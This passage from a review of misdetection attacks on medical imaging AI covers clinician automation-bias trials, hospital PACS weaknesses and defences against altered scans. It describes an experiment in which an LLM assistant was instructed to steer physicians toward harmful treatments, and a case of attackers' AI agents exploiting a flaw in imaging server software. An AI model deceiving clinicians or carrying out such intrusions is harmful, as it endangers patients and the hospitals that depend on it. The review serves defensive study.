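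The 7-point loss is also close to the loss Tschandl and colleagues found, although the two papers emphasize opposite dangers. They differ more on the benefit of correct advice, which was only 3 points here. Dermatologists who were wrong also switched to the AI's correct answer more often in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), about 46% of the time, compared with 10% in the study by Küper and colleagues.

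The scoring may explain part of that difference. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as "malignant" only above 60 and as "benign" only up to 40. A dermatologist who gave a melanoma a score of 30, then moved to 55 because of the AI's score of 80, would have changed their opinion considerably, but the answer would still be scored as wrong and the advice as rejected. In a clinic, that change might be enough to prompt a biopsy.

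*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 members of the public, all using an AI tool for diagnosing skin disease, with different kinds of explanation. When a language model explained the AI's answer in fluent prose, the public's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and the explanation was convincing. Medical students deferred to wrong answers more than the physicians did. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes the results.

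Xu suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a beginner treats it as part of the evidence. This matters for phone apps that assess moles, because a fluent explanation could make a false result more persuasive, and the user may have no doctor to correct it.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. A clinic that displays the AI's result as soon as the image opens could therefore lose much of the protection that experienced staff provide.

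### Written advice from language models

A language model can give wrong advice on any case a doctor describes to it, even one without images. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors against such advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference material.

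Half the physicians could see ChatGPT's original advice. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

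About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point gap includes participants who never looked at the advice and appears to include the three cases without errors, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong answer was probably larger. However, no group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

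The errors might also have lowered scores just as much if they had come from a source other than AI. The trial can't rule this out, since no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Gaube and colleagues made that kind of comparison for X-rays and found that wrong advice did as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert, which supports this explanation.

Whether doctors place special faith in machines or accept plausible advice from any source hardly matters to the patient, but it matters more for the choice of remedy. Teaching doctors about the limits of AI should help if the problem is special faith in machines, but it may do little if they tend to accept any plausible advice. The physicians in this trial had already had 20 hours of such teaching. An attacker who alters one widely used system can also affect far more patients than one mistaken colleague can.

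People can accept a recommendation even when they trust it less. Choudhury and colleagues gave each of 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. On average, participants reported less trust in the wrong ones but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%), compared with 84% of the correct ones. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points, so they had reason to notice that it was wrong about half the time. Nurses don't normally make diagnoses alone, and the researchers say the results do not establish what would happen in real care.

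Experience made a clear difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read fictional breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every report had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. The difference therefore can't come from one set of cases being harder, as the gap in the mammography table could.

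| Residents | Correct management, reasonable estimate | Correct management, misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, though each percentage comes from only 25 answers. The advanced residents seem to have recognised that the estimates were misleading. They typically rated their confidence in them at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 out of 5 for the less experienced group. All the residents read descriptions of the findings instead of looking at images, which may have made it easier to see that an estimate did not match the findings.

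### An assistant instructed to mislead

In earlier trials, each person received one piece of wrong advice per case, and the advice did not adapt to their response. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) tested a conversational assistant instructed to mislead. It is the clearest experiment on deliberate deception of clinicians by a medical AI.

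The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from an AI assistant. Each physician used the same language model under two sets of instructions. The model was instructed to guide them towards the correct option in the "aligned" condition and towards a harmful one in the "adversarial" condition. The physicians did not know that the instructions differed. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

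| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions that the assistant tried to influence. In the adversarial condition, about a quarter of decisions were neither correct nor the harmful option the assistant promoted, so it could worsen a decision even when the physician did not choose that option. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected, unlike the advanced residents in the breast imaging study. The physicians were working in their own field.

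Of the 190 participants who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd, but only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. A single doctor may put a strange answer down to an ordinary mistake, but reports of odd behaviour might still be useful to a hospital that collected them from many doctors.

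The effect looks larger in this comparison than it would against physicians working unaided. The aligned assistant also steered physicians, towards the right answer, so they would probably have scored below 83% alone. This matters less for the harmful decisions, because experts in the field would be unlikely to choose a harmful option half the time without help, but the experiment's summary includes no unaided rate to confirm this.

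The physicians also had no patient in front of them. On a ward, a nurse might question an order, or the next blood test might contradict the assistant. The researchers set the assistant's instructions themselves, but an attacker would first have to gain control of them. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to make the final decision are not enough to keep conversational AI safe. Their results support this conclusion for an assistant as persuasive as the one they tested, but not necessarily for software that only displays "disease detected" or "not detected".

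### Warnings and nudges

The simplest countermeasure is to remind people that AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants pretended to be clinicians and looked for a fictional disease in pictures of tissue. They judged whether dark or light cells were more common, which was easy enough to do without help. An AI system advised them on 60 pictures and made systematic errors. They then judged another 25 pictures alone.

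In the first experiment, researchers told some of the 175 university students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias had a similar protective effect on later decisions.

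The third experiment added a group that received the warning but no AI. The people with AI help still made more errors than that group, so the warning protected them only partly. It made no significant difference whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives. In the mammography study with real software, by contrast, the harm came from missed cancers, but judging the colour of cells requires much less searching than finding a tumour.

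The repeated errors suggest that people who learn a false pattern from a corrupted system may keep applying it after the hospital has repaired the system. Sánchez describes another possible lasting effect, loss of skill, from a study of colonoscopy. After doctors had used AI routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If skills do fade, clinicians will find it harder to notice when the software is wrong.

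*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific signal in 72 physicians with training in AI. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, they diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The chatbot here was ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians may have seen the advice alone, while the treatment group also saw a nudge, a prompt that influences a choice without restricting it. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and rated its advice on the current case with a number and a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

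Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which part of the nudge helped. The rating seems more likely to have helped, because ChatGPT's general accuracy doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong.

The traffic light worked under favourable conditions. Only the advice was false, so three other models could use the accurate case descriptions to spot the errors. This resembles an attack on the software's output. If an attacker had altered the patient's image or record instead, all three models would have worked from the same false information, and the light might well have been green. The light is also another automated recommendation, and physicians could come to defer to it in the same way.

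A clinic could instead have clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, as Xu's results on order suggest. This takes time and cannot eliminate the problem, since the people Tschandl and colleagues tested answered first and still did worse after wrong advice. But it leaves a record of the clinician's initial diagnosis. If the software later turns out to have been compromised, the hospital could use those records to find the patients whose diagnoses the software changed.

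### No trial covers the whole attack

Of these experiments, only the one by Barrit and colleagues used a deliberately hostile AI. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues and in the nudge trial, researchers deliberately inserted errors into finished advice, which imitates tampering with a system's output. Tschandl and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a remote possible cause of faulty AI, but they rearranged the network's probabilities directly rather than attacking it. In the mammography study with commercial software, the software produced the errors itself.

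None of these trials tested every step from an attack to a clinician's decision. A complete test would attack a working diagnostic model through its images, sensors or training data, send the false result through the clinic's normal software to a clinician who could also see the image, and record what the clinician decided to do for the patient. The experiment by Barrit and colleagues examined clinical decisions made with a hostile model, but it used past cases and did not involve breaking into any system. In the CT-GAN study, radiologists and a screening model examined the same altered lung scans separately, so the radiologists never had to decide whether to believe the model.

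An attack's success rate and the rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice are probably related, so multiplying them would not reliably estimate how often attacks mislead clinicians. In the skin experiments by Tschandl and colleagues, people switched to the network's answer more often when the network gave it a much higher probability than theirs. Ordinary errors can come with middling probabilities, but the white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues produced wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence. Clinicians might therefore follow an attacked model more readily than one making an ordinary error. But an attack can make a model classify an obvious melanoma as harmless, and a dermatologist would probably reject that however confident the model was.

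The trials also included far more wrong advice than a clinician would expect from a working product, from about a fifth of cases to just over half, so participants had many chances to learn that the software was unreliable. A radiologist whose software has made few noticeable mistakes for a year would have less reason to doubt a single falsified result. None of these experiments lasted long enough to build that kind of trust.

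## What is known from hospitals, devices and real intrusions

To falsify a diagnosis outside a laboratory, an attacker also needs access to the equipment. Evidence about how hard that is to get comes from authorised tests, in which a hospital lets researchers try to break in, and from real intrusions by criminals or spies. It also comes from weaknesses that researchers and manufacturers find in products, usually without any sign that anyone has exploited them.

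The clearest examples from hospitals, devices and real intrusions between 2019 and 2026 include no confirmed case in which someone falsified a patient's diagnosis by attacking a scan or an AI system. Finlayson and colleagues called their fraud scenarios hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues reported no real poisoning of a health system, and the 2019 survey by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found sensor attacks only in laboratories.

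### A test in a working hospital

While developing CT-GAN, the program that adds tumours to lung scans or removes them, Mirsky and colleagues tested the security of a hospital's radiology department with its permission. In 30 seconds, they connected a small, cheap computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. They could then control the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

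The researchers scanned a medical dummy to see what the device could pick up. The scanner's workstation sent the images over the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal web viewer. The other went to the PACS server over a connection that should have been encrypted, but the researchers were surprised to find that they could read those images too. Within ten minutes, they had also obtained the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff.

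From that position, an attacker could have changed any scan from that machine before a radiologist saw it. The paper says the team both intercepted and manipulated scans in the hospital, but it describes only the interception in detail. The team used a dummy, so the test changed no patient's diagnosis. In a separate experiment, radiologists misread scans that CT-GAN had altered. Each half of the attack has therefore worked on its own, but for ethical reasons nobody has run the two together on a patient.

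A single hospital can't show how common these weaknesses were. The researchers reported them to the hospital's IT staff and the PACS software vendor. If the faulty encryption came from that software, the vendor's other customers may have had the same problem.

How many scans an intruder could alter depends on where they get in. Mirsky and colleagues explain that an intruder who controls the scanner's workstation or the PACS server can access every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can access only the scans that radiologist opens. Controlling the radiologist's computer might be enough for someone who wants to harm a particular patient and knows who will read the scan.

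### Servers that anyone on the internet can reach

An attacker can reach a hospital's image server without entering the building if the server answers requests from the internet. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues ran what they describe as a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and counted 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed this way. The two groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could overstate the total.

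Some of the servers that answered may have required a password or held only test data. But a password doesn't always keep attackers out. Mirsky and colleagues cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who showed how to exploit such web portals to view and modify a patient's three-dimensional scan. They also found that in 2018 alone, other people had published seven ready-made programs for attacking PACS servers.

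The count is now seven years old, and the number of reachable servers could have risen or fallen since. Health Imaging's *Medical imaging group calls for PACS security checks* reports 275 million vulnerable exams. That figure can't be compared with the earlier server count because one large server can hold many exams.

Hospitals also tend to leave old security flaws unfixed. Finlayson and colleagues describe how slowly hospitals changed the codes they use to record diseases. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a version from 1978, although its replacement had existed since 1990, and switching could cost a major health centre up to $20 million. Installing a security update is a much smaller job, but it can be difficult for the same reason. Medical software is often part of one large system that is expensive to change.

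### Weaknesses that led to recalls

*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, November 2026) describes the recall of a widely used picture archiving and communication system (PACS) made by Intelerad Medical Systems. A flaw in the software lets an attacker take over an administrator's session, then modify or delete patients' studies and lock out legitimate users. Yesil mentions no case in which anyone did this.

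The FDA put the recall in Class 2, the middle of its three classes. That class covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Hospitals can keep using IntelePACS, but Intelerad has told them to restrict access while it develops patches.

Other imaging products have had comparable flaws:

| Product | Weakness | What an intruder might do |
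|---|---|---|
| IntelePACS | Takeover of an administrator's session | Change or delete studies, lock out staff |
| GE Centricity Universal Viewer and related products (earlier recall) | Outsiders can identify the service login | Enter the system and change patient data |
| GE Centricity Universal Viewer (January 2026) | A workstation may expose users' login details | Change data or disrupt the system |
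| INFINITT PACS | Upload of unauthorised files | Possibly take over the system |

The two GE entries come from the FDA's notices for the earlier recall and the 2026 recall. GE found the 2026 flaw during routine testing. A GE spokesperson told The HIPAA Journal, a publication about health privacy, that an attacker would need direct physical access to the workstation and that the company had received no reports of unauthorised access to patient data. This is some reassurance, but unauthorised access could go unreported, because an intruder who logs in with an employee's password appears in the records as that employee.

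A researcher at the Shadowserver Foundation, which looks for insecure systems on the internet, found the INFINITT flaws. The HIPAA Journal reports that INFINITT has since fixed them. Security flaws can affect scanners as well as archives. Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, describes a Class 2 recall over a flaw in how a connected server checks who is logging in.

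These flaws are in the archives, viewers and servers around an AI model, not in the model itself. Even a model with no weaknesses would misdiagnose a patient if one of these systems supplied an image with the tumour edited out.

### Attackers' AI agents and a medical imaging server

Most known attacks on hospitals have stolen data or stopped services. Mirsky and colleagues describe a wave of both in 2018, and Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that attacks on healthcare have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable. Everyone notices ransomware at once because it makes files unusable until the victim pays, whereas a misdetection attack has to leave everything apparently working.

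A September 2026 intrusion came closer to diagnostic systems by targeting MONAI Label, free software that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone told a group of AI agents to "obtain shell access" to several East Asian universities' servers, meaning the ability to run commands on them. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program for security testing, and chose their own methods.

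Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server. On the MONAI Label server, they found a previously unreported flaw that let someone without an account write files outside the upload folder. They were exploiting it about 11 minutes after they began mapping the application.

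The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) adds that full control of the server came later, in a separate session. Amazon, whose security team investigated, has confirmed this for one university server. It believes the attacker broke into a second university's network the same way but has not confirmed it. Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to China, based partly on the language of the prompts and the choice of targets, but has not established that a government was involved.

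Neither Constantin nor The Hacker News describes the attacker changing a scan, a label or a diagnosis. The other targets were a database and a server with graphics processors, so the attacker was probably after university computers in general rather than medical images.

Even so, an intruder with full control of that server could have poisoned a model's training data by altering scans or their labels. Tamang's backdoor needed only about 47 altered X-rays. The effect on patients would have been indirect, because this was a research server and many research models never reach a clinic.

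The developers corrected the source code on October 19, but on November 21 The Hacker News reported that users still had no corrected version to install. Two days later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies until November 26 to deal with it. By that date a corrected version was available, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). The software also requires no login by default, so a research group that never changed the settings would have had no password on its server.

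### How a falsified diagnosis could go unnoticed

Amazon was able to reconstruct the intrusion because the attacker had left the agents' control panel, which held the full history of prompts and results, open on the internet without a password. A more careful attacker would have left much less evidence, and one who changed a single scan and then withdrew would have left even less.

Suppose an attacker removes a tumour from a patient's lung scan and a doctor finds the cancer a year later. The hospital may well review the case, and a radiologist will check the stored scan for a missed tumour. Because that scan shows healthy lung, the radiologist would naturally conclude that the cancer grew quickly after it was taken, and the review would confirm the false result.

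If the attacker had only added noise, the reviewer would see the tumour, and the hospital would probably record the software's miss as an ordinary error. The hospital would discover the noise only if it still had an untouched copy of the image to compare, or ran a test designed to find such noise.

Later tests are more likely to expose a false positive, but doctors are used to false positives too and would seldom suspect an attack.

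The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence against one or two isolated attacks, but stronger evidence against frequent ones. If these attacks were being used for large-scale billing fraud, for example, at least some cases should have surfaced, because the staff involved might report it and insurers look for unusual patterns.

### Who would gain from a false result

Finlayson and colleagues develop fraud further than any other motive. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Their dermatology scenario starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might require a deep learning system to confirm from a dermoscopic image that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then add noise to the image so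 that the system always confirmed the need for surgery.

The doctor takes and sends the picture, so this attack wouldn't require breaking into anything, which makes it more believable than most. The doctor would still need the insurer's model or a good substitute for it. In the black-box test by Finlayson and colleagues, the skin model classified 38% of altered images correctly, so a doctor with only a substitute might have many claims refused. Refusals would do the doctor little harm unless the insurer became suspicious of the pattern.

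The radiology scenario involves much more money. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study that put the median revenue from a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval. Trials of such drugs often measure tumour burden, the amount of tumour visible on scans. If the FDA required a deep learning system to measure this, a company could add noise to the scans to make its drug appear to work. It could even release the images afterwards without anyone seeing the change.

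This fraud would work only if nobody repeated the measurement by hand, because a radiologist who measured the tumours again would get their true size. A second measurement wouldn't reveal the fraud if the tumours themselves had been edited in the scans, as CT-GAN does. In a blinded trial, the company's staff also aren't supposed to know which patients received the drug, and adding noise to everyone's scans would improve both groups' results alike. The experiments by Finlayson and colleagues don't settle whether noise could reliably shrink a measurement, since the model they attacked gave a yes-or-no answer.

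In the ophthalmology scenario, the attacker is an insurer that must pay for a vitrectomy, an operation to remove the gel inside the eye, whenever a deep learning system confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer can't change this rule, but it could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. The savings would probably be small, because surgeons generally reserve vitrectomy for advanced disease. The insurer would also need access to the images before the system analysed them, which insurers seldom have. An ophthalmologist could commit the reverse fraud by putting a patch on the camera lens to produce positive results, but the insurer would almost certainly notice a clinic where every patient tested positive.

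Mirsky and colleagues consider a patient who fakes a car accident, adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan and claims compensation. Such evidence is very hard to refute, and the payout could be large. They expect this attacker to choose a small clinic, because its network is often simpler than a hospital's and is sometimes connected directly to the internet.

They also describe a form of extortion in which a criminal alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. The hospital would have to doubt every scan in its archive, and the threat might work even if the criminal had altered nothing. Unlike the frauds, this attack requires telling the victim, so it may be the most likely to produce a first confirmed case, though a hospital that paid might keep quiet about it.

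The remaining motive is to harm or remove one person. Mirsky and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws from an election. The attacker would need to know where and when the scan was due, or arrange it by deception. Follow-up tests would reveal that the diagnosis was false, but close to an election the candidate might withdraw before then. An attacker who wanted to kill someone would more likely hide a real disease, which requires a target who is already seriously ill and a good deal of patience.

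### Whether an attacker would use something simpler

Attackers can achieve most of these goals more easily, without gradients or a copy of the model. A dishonest doctor can invent a procedure or bill for a more expensive one. The Florida dermatologist didn't have to fool any software. An intruder who controls a PACS could delete a scan or replace it with another patient's, and someone who can edit the written report only needs to change a word or two.

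Finlayson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that some doctors already bill for the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time, and suggest that choosing billing codes to raise a payment is arguably itself an adversarial attack. They also acknowledge that a fraudster could skip the calculation and submit a real image of the disease from someone else.

They reply that software could catch the swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. It could also search all the images a clinic had previously submitted and flag any that seemed to come from the same body. If a dermatologist used one genuine photograph of a melanoma to bill for 50 healthy patients, the second check should flag it when it appeared under another name. If the dermatologist instead added noise to photographs of the 50 patients' own moles, each photograph would still match its patient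 and nobody else, so neither check should flag it.

This reply holds only where somebody runs such checks, and Finlayson and colleagues say only that algorithms "could be designed" to run them. Comparison with earlier images is also impossible for a patient who has none. Without working checks, swapping the image is both easier and more convincing than adding faint noise to a picture of a healthy mole. The swapped image shows real disease, so it will satisfy a human reviewer as well as the software, while the noise fools only the software.

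Since 2019, fraudsters have also been able to use image generators. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists identified as fake only about a third of the chest X-rays that generators had made from a healthy person's real X-ray. A fake made from the patient's own image might keep enough of the anatomy to pass an identity check while showing disease to anyone who looked. If so, fraudsters have little reason to use adversarial noise, except in borderline cases where a visible edit isn't needed.

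The objection applies more to outsiders than to people who submit images as part of their work. A criminal who has broken into a hospital's network can already make money from ransomware, and would earn nothing from secretly falsifying scans unless someone had paid for a particular false result. A doctor or a company running a trial already handles the images and has a direct interest in the result, so attacking a model becomes worthwhile for them once its output decides whether they are paid.

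The MONAI Label intrusion weakens one version of the objection, that few people have the skills. Its operator chose the targets and set the goal, and the agents did the technical work. They failed at most of what they tried, but failed attempts take an attacker little effort when software makes them. The intrusion doesn't show why an attacker would alter a scan once inside.

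## Tests of defences

A hospital can try to stop a misdetection attack by strengthening the model, screening the images that reach it, verifying where each file came from, or having people check the finding. Researchers have run many experiments on the first two defences, but most of what they propose for the last two is still advice.

### Training a model on attacked images

The retraining that Hirano and colleagues tried is a simple form of adversarial training. The standard form, which Mądry and colleagues set out in 2017, calculates a new attack on every training image. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss an attacker could cause:

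min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct diagnosis, δ the attacker's change and E the average over all training images. The inner maximum is an attack, which PGD approximates. The program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. It has to calculate a new attack after each adjustment because the old one was based on the previous weights. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

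The linear toy model shows why the method can cost ordinary accuracy. An attacker who wants to hide a disease can lower the score to

*z* − ε( |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ| )

With the weights and budget from the earlier example, that is a drop of about 3 points. If training cut the sum of the weights from about 150 to 50, the attacker could lower the score by only 1 point. But the model would reach that lower sum largely by ignoring pixels that carry weak evidence, and thousands of these pixels together can be useful for classifying unattacked images.

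Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training on three cancer tasks in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans, and trained a convolutional network on each set to classify lesions as malignant or not. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.004, or one brightness level. They also tested a detector that rejects altered images before they reach the classifier. Half the test images were altered, except in the top row.

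| Protection | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unaltered images only | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Each unprotected model's accuracy on altered images was about equal to its error rate on unaltered ones, so the attack evidently reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. An attacker who knew the correct diagnoses would leave the wrong answers alone and could push accuracy close to zero.

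The averages also don't show how much accuracy each retrained model lost on unaltered images, but they set a limit. If altered images were no easier than unaltered ones, the retrained MRI model must have scored at least 87.9% on the unaltered ones, a loss of at most 4.5 points. By the same reasoning, the CT model lost nothing, while the mammogram model could have lost up to about 10 points. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the images.

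The detector's figures are not quite comparable with the others because they exclude the altered images it rejects, whereas the retrained model has to diagnose every image. A rejected scan means a delay for the patient, which is better than a false result but worse than a correct one.

In the 2026 biomedical experiments on brittle features, adversarial training protected against faint noise, preserving most of the accuracy that ordinary models lost under attack. But developers still need to check separately for missed disease, because the retraining by Hirano and colleagues made pneumonia slightly easier to hide.

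The method prepares a model only for the kind and size of change its developers used in training. There is no reason to expect it to expose an edited tumour or remove a backdoor.

Attackers often use the training images to calculate a universal pattern, but keeping those images private may not prevent the attack. Joel and colleagues cite work by Minagi and colleagues, who built working patterns for medical models from everyday photographs alone.

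### Detectors that look for altered images

A detector tries to flag altered images without changing the diagnostic model. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) presents the newest detector tested on several kinds of medical image. A directional attack pushes the result toward a particular wrong answer, such as "healthy" for a patient with pneumonia.

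One defence adds random noise to each image and runs the model again. For example, an attack might lower an X-ray's pneumonia score from 0.95 to 0.40, and adding noise might return it to 0.90. The score for an unaltered healthy X-ray might only go from 0.10 to 0.12. The program repeats the test eight times with different noise and flags the image if the median change in score exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes on unaltered images. If those changes follow a bell curve, this threshold will falsely flag about 5% of unaltered images.

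Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska explain that the noise is small compared with the image but large compared with the attacker's change, so it destroys that change. This explanation is incomplete, because in the linear toy model random noise mostly cancels out and would leave the attacker's 3 points in place. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so a change calculated for one exact image can stop working when the surrounding pixels change.

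The researchers tested three networks, including a vision transformer, on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. They used PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. The table gives the average share of altered images the detector caught, followed by the share of unaltered images it wrongly flagged.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
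| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Overall, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks, with 3.0% false alarms. These figures leave out images the model had misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change the result. Including both lowered detection to 86.1% for ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays. Missing a failed attack doesn't harm the patient, but it means losing a warning that someone is trying. The detector did best on X-rays the model had classified correctly with a clear margin, catching 98.0%, but attackers have good reason to choose borderline images.

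The attacker in these tests had full access to the diagnostic model but ignored the detector. The attacks also stopped as soon as the label changed, which left many images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise could push them back across it. The PGD attack by Finlayson and colleagues continued until the model was nearly 100% confident in the wrong label. An attacker who did the same, and checked at each step that the image still fooled the model after random noise was added, would be a much harder test of the detector.

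Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise makes such an attack difficult to build, and they present this as settled in their conclusion. But they did not try to build one, and other results give reason to doubt the claim. Brown and colleagues made patches that worked at many angles by averaging over random placements, and an attacker could average over random noise in the same way. Han and colleagues had already found that the network still misclassified most of their altered heart recordings after they added noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their detector would work less well on patches, but expect people to notice a patch on an X-ray.

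Joel and colleagues compared five detectors. Two were complete neural networks, and three were simpler classifiers that used numbers taken from inside a network. They trained all five on images altered by one method, then tested them on images altered by three methods, including PGD. The table shows the detectors' accuracy against PGD with a budget of 0.004. Half the images were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

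| Detector | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

No detector was best in every test. ResNet was perfect on two kinds of scan, but on brain MRI its accuracy fell to 73.3% against the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, while the random forest reached 96.5%. Smaller changes were harder to detect and often escaped detection, but they also did less damage to the diagnosis.

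Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images are easy to detect from a network's internal activations. In their tests too, the attacker knew the diagnostic model but did not try to evade the detector. Joel and colleagues describe an arms race between defences and attacks that get around them, and advise close supervision by clinicians for now.

Detecting edited anatomy is a different problem, because the edit need not make the network malfunction. Ali, Basha and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles*, built a detector for brain scans in which someone has added or removed a tumour. It combines features from a neural network with measurements of edges and texture. They report 91.5% accuracy on 1,378 scans, but an AUROC of only 0.80. Given the mix of altered and unaltered scans, both figures can hold only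 if the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed about a fifth of the altered scans.

The real scans came from a cancer archive and an Alzheimer's study, so the detector may have partly learned differences between collections. The performance of such detectors can also depend on which tool made the edits. Ali and colleagues list an earlier detector that recognised edits made by GANs but failed on edits made by diffusion models, which many newer image generators use.

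### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose someone has altered 1 scan in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. A million scans would include 100 altered ones and 999,900 genuine ones.

| | Altered | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 would be real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if *r* is the share of scans that are altered, *s* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

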